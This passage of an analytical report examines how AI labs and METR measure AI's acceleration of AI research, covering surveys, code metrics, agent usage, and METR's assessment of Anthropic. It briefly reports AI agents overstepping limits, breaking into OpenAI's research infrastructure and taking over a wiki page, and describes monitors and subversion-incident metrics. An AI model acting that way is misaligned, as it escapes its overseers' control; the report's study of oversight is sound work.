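| 2 | 94% | 6.4-fold | 9.4-fold |

Reallocating effort therefore raises the apparent gain more than it raises the true gain. Someone who asks, "How long would this week's work have taken me without AI?" is estimating the last column.

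The gap between time saved and value gained is widest for "Cadillac tasks", which *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) defines as tasks people do only because AI has made them quick. One of the two researchers began using Claude Code to build personal apps that would once have taken months. The time saved was enormous, but he had built almost no such apps before, which suggests that they were not worth much to him.

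Useful work can also pile up at the next step. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' software output rose by less. With AI agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

### What staff report

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but estimated producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. The difference would make sense if people spend much of the time they save on less important tasks.

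Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample was also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

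Records of actual work depend less on memory, but they still don't measure how valuable the work was. METR (2026) used transcripts from coding agents to estimate that seven of its technical staff were between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the tasks they did with AI. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the real uplift, which it thinks was substantially lower.

Surveys inside AI companies matter more for a fast takeoff, but some have been very small. Anthropic asked 16 staff whether Claude Opus 4.6could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Their answers were Anthropic's main evidence that the model could not automate AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects to both the sample size and the answer options. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as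 a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% gave the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

Anthropic also told staff in the survey that it would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a dangerous capability level, and the survey's key table referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five people at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also doubted that staff could judge how much a model they had barely used would improve with better tools.

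METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from this model automating research was very low, but it based this on its own tests and the model's months in public use. The flaws it found would mostly make AI look less capable, while questions about productivity tend to make AI look more useful than it is. METR recommends larger samples, neutral wording and finer answer options, and suggests asking managers how much more valuable their employees' work has become.

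Developers in the 2025 trial overstated their uplift from AI by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026 to about 2.7-fold, though nobody knows whether people have become better or worse at judging their own uplift.

### From eight times the code to the pace of research

Kwa approached the question from the company's output. Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI has helped with nothing else, then:

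researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This result hardly depends on how well coding can replace other work. Uplift is 2.75 if σ is 0.5 and 2.91 if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, researchers now spend 17% of their time coding, so AI must have made coding 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If σ is 2, they spend 83% of their time coding, and AI needs to have made it only 4.8 times as fast. Anthropic could find out which case is closer to the truth by recording how its researchers spend their time.

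The share of time researchers originally spent coding matters much more, but Kwa keeps it fixed at half. Uplift would be 1.9 if the share were 30% and 4.3 if it were 70%.

The calculation also treats all code as equally valuable. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task with AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Correcting for both problems lowers the estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it.

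To account for limited compute, Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the overall pace rises with researcher uplift to the power 0.55 when compute is fixed. An uplift of 2.8 then makes AI research and development about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. The eightfold rise in code is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling its pace of progress. METR later examined that claim from inside the company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

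### What would change forecasters' minds

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, whether AI progress would triple in speed. METR (2025) defined this as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

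METR then asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement disappeared. AI beating people on RE-Bench would have changed the forecasts little, because many forecasters already expected it to happen by 2027. One pointed out that the benchmark did not seem to test novelty or open-ended planning. The forecasting experts thought a tripling would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were much more skeptical.

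The probabilities come from only 18 participants, so they are weak evidence about what will happen. They are more useful for deciding what to test, and they suggest that long, open-ended projects would be more informative than further day-long tasks. But such projects would not resolve the disagreement about how faster AI progress would affect the world. For each of four extreme outcomes, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when METR asked both groups to assume that AI progress had become ten times as fast.

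## What AI companies report about automating their own research

AI companies have records of every code change, experiment and agent session, which no outside trial can match. Anthropic and OpenAI published some of this data in 2026, and it shows that AI agents do a large and fast-growing amount of research work. But most of the figures measure what goes into research or how busy researchers are, and very few show whether models are improving faster as a result.

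### Metrics that companies could track

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen metrics for the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress and the quality of human oversight. It recommends using several together because none tracks automation perfectly. For example, it would be worrying if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work.

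The table lists the metrics they recommend to particular groups, with a weakness of each.

| Metric | What it counts | Who could collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI R&D evaluations | AI's scores on test research tasks | Companies | Most tests cover software engineering, and few cover choosing ideas |
| Trials comparing people and AI | Performance on the same work | Companies, with much more effort | Participants may hold back the tasks AI helps with most |
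| Staff surveys | Researchers' estimates of their own speedup | Companies, with questions from outsiders | People misjudge their own speed |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each kind of work | Companies, with outsiders' time-tracking software | Less time on a task may mean that AI does it or that nobody does |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Important choices in which AI takes part | Companies, and governments in confidence | Staff may ask AI for advice without recording it |
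| Oversight retrospectives | Errors in AI's work that got past reviewers | Companies, with the most effort | Nobody can count errors that no one has found |
| Subversion incidents | Cases of AI working against its developers' controls | Companies, and governments in confidence | A rise may only reflect better detection |
| AI permission lists | What AI may do in a company's systems | Companies | A permission doesn't show how often AI uses it |
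| Researcher headcount | Number of research staff | Companies, and outsiders from public sources | A company may keep hiring while AI does more of the work |
| Distribution of compute | How much compute each activity uses | Companies, governments in confidence, and outsiders from public sources | A short sample may be unusual |
| Capital share | Share of research spending that goes to capital, mainly compute | Companies, and governments in confidence | Chip prices and larger experiments also change it |

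Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect it confidentially and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry.

### Why compute's share of spending is informative

The capital share compares what a company pays for machines with what it pays for people:

capital share = compute spending ÷ (compute spending + staff spending)

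If AI takes over research work, the company pays for compute instead of salaries, so compute's share of research spending rises. It would approach 100% if AI did all the research. The data come from financial accounts rather than people's memories, and they reflect what managers think is worth paying for. A company can cheaply produce millions of lines of useless code, but it is unlikely to keep spending billions on AI researchers that don't help.

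Compute's share of spending is also evidence about the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. As compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the share rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

However, a rising share could also indicate a bottleneck, as in Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic case, where experiments have to grow with frontier models. Telling the two apart requires knowing how much of the compute runs AI researchers and how much runs their experiments.

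The trend in the share is more informative than its level. Estimates for OpenAI in 2024 already ranged from 59% to 88%, depending on what counts as research, even though AI did little of the research then.

### Anthropic's code and experiments

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Kwa used the article's figure for code per engineer, an eightfold rise since 2024, to estimate uplift.

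Engineers now write only a fifth of the code, but this does not mean they are five times as productive. Redwood Research argued in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Anthropic itself says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

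The two code figures are also hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of the code, the remaining 20% of an eightfold total would mean that each engineer now writes 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024. That is hard to believe, since Anthropic quotes an employee who had written no code for about five months. If engineers now write half as much by hand as in 2024, Claude's share must be about 94%. Either the true share is well above 80%, or Anthropic credits people with code they didn't write.

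Some of the extra work is useful but would never have happened without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic would be very unlikely to have assigned someone to them for that long.

Anthropic's experiments are closer to research. Anthropic has each new Claude model speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Because the task stays the same, this is one of the better series for comparing models, though it covers only work with a fixed goal that a computer can score.

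In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

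Anthropic also tested research judgment on 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice. Models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview 64%. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Because Anthropic picked only moments when the researchers had chosen badly, the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers.

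### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure AI's role in the whole research process. Its paper *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the work AI does, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company allocates compute.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, including 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff do each kind of work and how much AI takes part. A separate Claude model then rated the work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5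 (AI works with no human involvement). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Anthropic weighted the categories by staff time.

By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

The speedup implied by the 26% figure depends on what the weights measure. If they reflect how long the work took before AI, then even if Claude did its 26% instantly, research would be only 1 / 0.74, or 1.35 times as fast, apart from any help with the other 74%. If they reflect how long the work takes today, and Claude has made its part ten times as fast, the same tasks would have taken 0.26 × 10 + 0.74, or 3.3 times as long before AI.

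An index weighted by current staff time would also barely count work that AI did entirely alone, because that work would take almost no staff time. The index could therefore miss full automation, the change that matters most for an intelligence explosion. More generally, a reader of Redwood Research's blog considers the fraction of work done by AI a nearly useless measure, because AI also changes which work a company does.

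The jump from less than 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how abrupt the change was. If Claude was already close to leading many categories in February, a modest improvement could have put it in the lead in all of them at once. However, the absence of fully autonomous work is only limited reassurance. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

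Human attention is already scarce compared with the amount of work Anthropic's agents do. The company analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from August, and its live monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000. A second monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the roughly 50 with the highest priority.

Anthropic measured compute use over a single week in July. It warns that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the compute split doesn't show how much effort goes into safety.

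### Agent use at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* gives the ratio as 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, including the hours of agents started by other agents. A researcher can run several agents at once, but three agents running all day don't necessarily do the work of three people.

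The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. If a researcher costs the company $1 million a year, or about $4,300 per working day, the median researcher's agents cost 14% as much as the researcher, and those at the 90th percentile cost 1.6 times as much. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than its prices, but chips that run research agents can't serve paying customers.

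Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimates how fast this use has recently grown, measured at constant prices. If use doubled every month for a year, it would grow about 4,000-fold. OpenAI's compute spending grows only about 3-fold a year, so the trend can't last long.

Growth in tokens is also a poor guide to growth in useful work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many, but the company's legal work is very unlikely to have grown that much.

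To see what the agents do, OpenAI used a classification of AI research work that Epoch AI published in Ho's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*. O*NET is a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks. Epoch AI's version divides AI research into six phases:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
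- Run: training, evaluations, hardware and serving models
- Analyze: experiments, models, their use and outside research
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions

OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens into these categories, all of which grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring runs also increased notably. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the tokens. That fits other evidence that people still choose the direction of research, but tokens are a bad measure of planning because a one-sentence decision to cancel a project may matter more than a thousand lines of code.

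A change in staff behavior is more convincing evidence. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, and one team ended its office hours after attendance fell. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the requests, so agents seem to have replaced one kind of help researchers used to get from colleagues.

### Success rates and human intervention

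OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July 2026, but over those months more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks required a person to step in at least once. By November, agents were finishing 46% of delegated tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

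These rates are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's announcement in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no minimum success rate, so a system that only occasionally finishes such a task could qualify.

Researchers also choose what to delegate. They probably avoid tasks they expect an agent to fail, which raises the success rate. As models improve, researchers hand over harder work, which lowers the rate, so it could stay steady even during rapid progress. Grouping tasks by length corrects for only part of this, because two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

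Anthropic reports a much higher success rate than OpenAI, 76% on its most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The two companies' rates aren't comparable, because Anthropic counts a session as successful only if Claude needed no corrections, while OpenAI also counts successes that took human help. Anthropic also groups tasks by how open-ended they are, and OpenAI by length. Both companies use AI to judge the outcomes.

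### Inputs, activity and results

AI companies report inputs to research, such as agent time and tokens, and research activity, such as code and experiments. Few of the published figures measure improvement in the models, which is the result that matters for a fast takeoff.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More than a billion agent decisions in a month | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, more than $600 of inference a day |
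| Activity | Eight times as much code per engineer, 26% of work led by Claude, 76% success on open-ended tasks | Record number of experiments per researcher, 46% success on tasks of two to four hours |
| Results | 52-fold speedup of a small training program, 97% of the gap closed in one safety project | OpenAI's own version of the ECI |

Even the results in Anthropic's column come from small projects, not its frontier models. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November 2026, lists lines of code and experiments as "outputs" alongside its capability index, though neither the code nor the experiments show that models got better.

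OpenAI's data from the summer of 2026 show that research activity can reach a record while a company cuts back work on its best models. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks from July 20, after its agents broke into its research infrastructure, and on August 7 it added restrictions on its Astra models. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to the Astra models in the workloads OpenAI analyzed fell 59%. Other models received 17% more, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI also notes that its compute had grown a lot since 2025, so agents may not have caused the increase in experiments.

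Anthropic argues that activity should be taken seriously. It says that breakthroughs like the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If so, faster coding and experimentation should lead to better models fairly directly. OpenAI is more cautious and expects the hardest tasks to automate, along with compute, to become the main constraints, so overall progress probably won't keep up with its activity figures.

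Estimates differ on how much more productive researchers must become to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling it would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, while Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough. The same internal data could therefore mean that a company is close to doubling its pace or very far from it.

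Measuring results directly avoids this problem but takes longer. METR (2026) points out that a capability index shows an acceleration only after a company has built the better model, and that one still has to subtract the contributions of human researchers and training compute. Measures of inputs and activity could give an earlier warning if researchers learned how closely these measures track later results.

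### Why outsiders can't reproduce the figures

The companies choose what to publish, and they have conflicting interests in the result. Reports of rapid automation impress customers and investors. OpenAI repeated its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay about how better models lead customers to find more work worth paying for. But evidence that AI is close to automating research could bring stricter regulation or trigger a company's own safety rules, so the figures are not necessarily too high.

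Companies can also leave embarrassing facts out of voluntary disclosures. Fortune (2026) reported that, days before OpenAI published its research figures, evidence emerged that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed the takeover.

Nobody can tell from these figures which company has automated more, because definitions differ between the companies and even within one. Anthropic measures its eightfold rise in code output against 2024 in one passage and against 2021–2025 in another, although output had already begun to rise in 2025. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure. Both companies use Epoch AI's work, but OpenAI sorts tokens by phase of research, while Anthropic rates its own task categories by level of automation.

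Replicating the figures would also require the full list of tasks, which neither company has published. Without it, outsiders can't have people rate the same work to check whether Claude overrates its own role. The tasks contain trade secrets, but a company could still publish its categories, their weights and the instructions it gave the AI raters.

OpenAI thinks governments should require companies to track and publish their progress toward automated research. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations monitor its metrics from inside the company. But the public may not see all the evidence these evaluators see. When METR examined Anthropic's pace of progress in October 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

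## The independent assessment of Anthropic's pace of progress

METR used Anthropic's internal records to test the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, and published the result on November 5, 2026. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI is now the main reason. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, with clear instructions and gradable results. If the conclusion is right, AI's help with research now shows in the models themselves as well as in counts of code and agent hours.

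A METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of other material Anthropic provided, which includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of its speedup from AI, and forecasts for a future model.

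Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, which neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR therefore relied on benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied. METR takes no payment from the companies it works with, though they give it tokens, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

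### How METR arrived at 1.9

The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scores aren't comparable with those of the public index. METR placed each Claude model on a timeline. For a model that Anthropic never released, it used the day most employees got access. It then estimated one growth rate for the period before October 2025 and another for the period since:

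acceleration = AECI points per year since October 2025 ÷ AECI points per year before

Anthropic's recent progress was an estimated 1.9 times as fast as its earlier progress, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user who redrew METR's graph puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

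Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was about 1.7 in the document Anthropic published with a recent Haiku model, and rose to 1.9 once METR added Anthropic's newer, unreleased models.

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa points out that the interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. These assumptions matter because the index has no natural unit. If the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty than METR's main analysis assumes, recent models have improved by more than their scores suggest. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone don't show whether the pace of progress barely increased or nearly tripled.

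The estimated acceleration also depends on the date of the break. When Anthropic analyzed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it got an acceleration of 1.86 with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 with the break at Opus 4.6, which came only two months before Mythos Preview. METR now has more models after the break, so its estimate depends less on any one of them.

Mythos Preview was so far above the old trend that it could have been a one-time jump. The newer internal models continue the steeper line, which makes a lasting change in the growth rate more plausible. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the graph well. If the faster growth starts ten weeks later, to allow time for the new model to affect research, the figure is 1.69. On this reading, progress did speed up, but by less than METR's central estimate.

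### Why other companies' models lower the estimate

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The first is that the index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the later rise is a correction and the true acceleration is smaller. The second is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Other companies' scores would then be inflated, and 1.9 could be the better estimate for Anthropic.

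The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread that was still active in November 2026. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. If AI research assistants had added a second acceleration to the first, one would expect the leading edge of the industry to have sped up twice, but it did not. The 2025 break could therefore be the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later than OpenAI.

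This is a serious objection to attributing the doubling to AI. It fits the lower estimate for the whole industry, and Epoch AI had already linked the earlier acceleration to reasoning models. But METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, so the two accounts differ mainly on what has kept progress fast since then. METR's evidence on that question is mostly secret.

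### Compute, AI and other causes

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic gave METR figures for the compute used in each area of training, but METR's public conclusion doesn't include a calculation that readers can repeat.

Such data could settle the matter because an acceleration driven by compute alone would require a jump in compute growth large enough to be obvious in a company's records of its training runs. As a rough calculation, if compute and software had each been adding 1.6 log points a year to effective compute, compute's contribution would have to triple to 4.8 log points to double the total growth rate. Compute would then be growing about 120-fold a year instead of 5-fold. Even a 1.3-fold acceleration would require compute to grow about 13-fold a year.

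Even if compute didn't grow faster over the whole period, a single training run could have been unusually large. dprkay suspects that METR's statement may apply to the change in slope rather than to the jump at Mythos Preview. More compute for experiments could also have helped researchers without appearing in the figures for training.

METR estimates that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls the figure a substantially uncertain guess. Its team reached it by weighing interviews, internal data and redacted evidence, not by using a formula. If the pace has doubled, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without it Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

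The interviews support more than one explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and people in its earlier studies had often overestimated their gains.

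AI is still mostly helping people rather than replacing them. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

The table separates the measurements from the judgments.

| Finding | Basis | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Data and a statistical model | Other reasonable assumptions give 1.1 to 2.9 |
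| The acceleration is 1.4 with all developers' models | Data and a statistical model | Companies may tune their models to benchmarks to different degrees |
| Anthropic's overall pace has about doubled | Judgment of most of METR's team, based partly on redacted evidence | METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Faster growth in training compute was not the cause | Internal data, interpreted by METR with confidence | One large run could still explain a jump |
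| AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration | Judgment | Anthropic's own staff disagree about the cause |
| No obvious bottleneck will stop further acceleration in the next year | Judgment | Anthropic redacted the details |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights the last of these findings. That finding may matter more for a fast takeoff than the doubling, because the debate is largely about whether compute and other limits will soon stop the gains.

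### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended heavily on redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

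METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It could not discuss key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can argue about how to fit the AECI graph, as dprkay did, but they can't check the attribution to AI or the claim about bottlenecks. METR also gave no separate acceleration figures for the stages of model training, which might have shown whether AI helps more with pretraining or with reinforcement learning.

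Seeing the evidence might not settle the argument, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure about them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

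Bot Mutiny lists other weaknesses in the process. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticized redactions. These weaknesses call for some caution, but METR disclosed them itself and kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

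### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The size of the speedup has consequences under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing risks from more capable models. The version that took effect in July 2026 sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes its two conditions:

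- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

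Her reading is reasonable, but METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained earlier rate. METR warned that Anthropic may have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025. If the fastest sustained rate was 18 AECI points a year instead of 15, the recent rate of 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast. On the other hand, the policy doesn't require proof that AI caused the acceleration, and Anthropic can meet the first condition by expecting a doubling before it happens.

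Anthropic had been more cautious in its August 2026 risk report. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It had become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvement.

METR also saw the private version of the risk report. Brinsa describes a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also called a true factor above 2 plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

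METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When METR reviewed the February report, it could still point to other evidence that the model was too weak to automate research, but by August it was in doubt whether models were still too weak.

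### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra argues that a doubled pace implies a far larger speedup of the researchers themselves. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better software has to make up the whole difference:

required speedup of software progress = 1 + 1 / software's share of earlier growth

Software progress would have to become three times as fast if it accounted for half of the earlier growth, or 2.5 times as fast if it accounted for two thirds. These values match Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

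Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute contribute equally to research, in a Cobb-Douglas function. Labor must then increase by the square of the required speedup, so a 2-fold to 3-fold speedup requires 4 to 9 times as much labor. She raises this to about 10 times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

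The estimate is sensitive to compute's share of research effort. If that share is two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill assume, labor must increase by the cube of the speedup, or 8-fold to 27-fold, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is close to the 12-fold gain in the Slack polls. This agreement only weakly supports her figure, because the polls were informal and her calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling. Someone who finds a tenfold uplift implausible could conclude that AI caused less of the doubling.

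She then considers what happens if better models keep increasing the uplift. A simple extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. The following calculation is simpler than a full model of research, but it shows how such a short time can result. Anthropic's last two years' worth of progress, measured at the old rate, took 12 months. Suppose that the pace is multiplied by g with each further two years' worth. The next step takes 12/g months, the one after it 12/g² months, and so on:

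total time for all further steps = 12 / (g − 1) months

If g is 2, all the remaining steps take one year in total. If g is 1.5, they take two years, and if g is 1.2, they take five. If g is 1, progress continues at twice the old pace without accelerating further. Real research would eventually fall behind this schedule, because training and testing a model take a minimum amount of time.

METR's data don't determine g. They show one change of pace, and METR's analysis fits a constant rate after it. A g of 2 follows only if AI caused the whole doubling and the next two years' worth of progress will have the same effect. METR's judgment that there are no obvious bottlenecks makes further acceleration more likely but doesn't indicate how much to expect.

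Mowshowitz finds the short timeline credible and was surprised that the doubling surprised so many people. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with her modeling, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If METR is right, that forecast was too low, which is a reason not to dismiss rapid compounding just because it sounds extreme.

The cost of inference is also a reason to expect the growth in uplift to slow. dprkay points out that OpenAI's heaviest users of agents doubled their daily token spending in about five weeks in the summer of 2026. Even if the tokens cost OpenAI a tenth of the listed price, it could afford only a few more doublings unless inference became cheaper.

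### From a doubled pace to a self-sustaining loop

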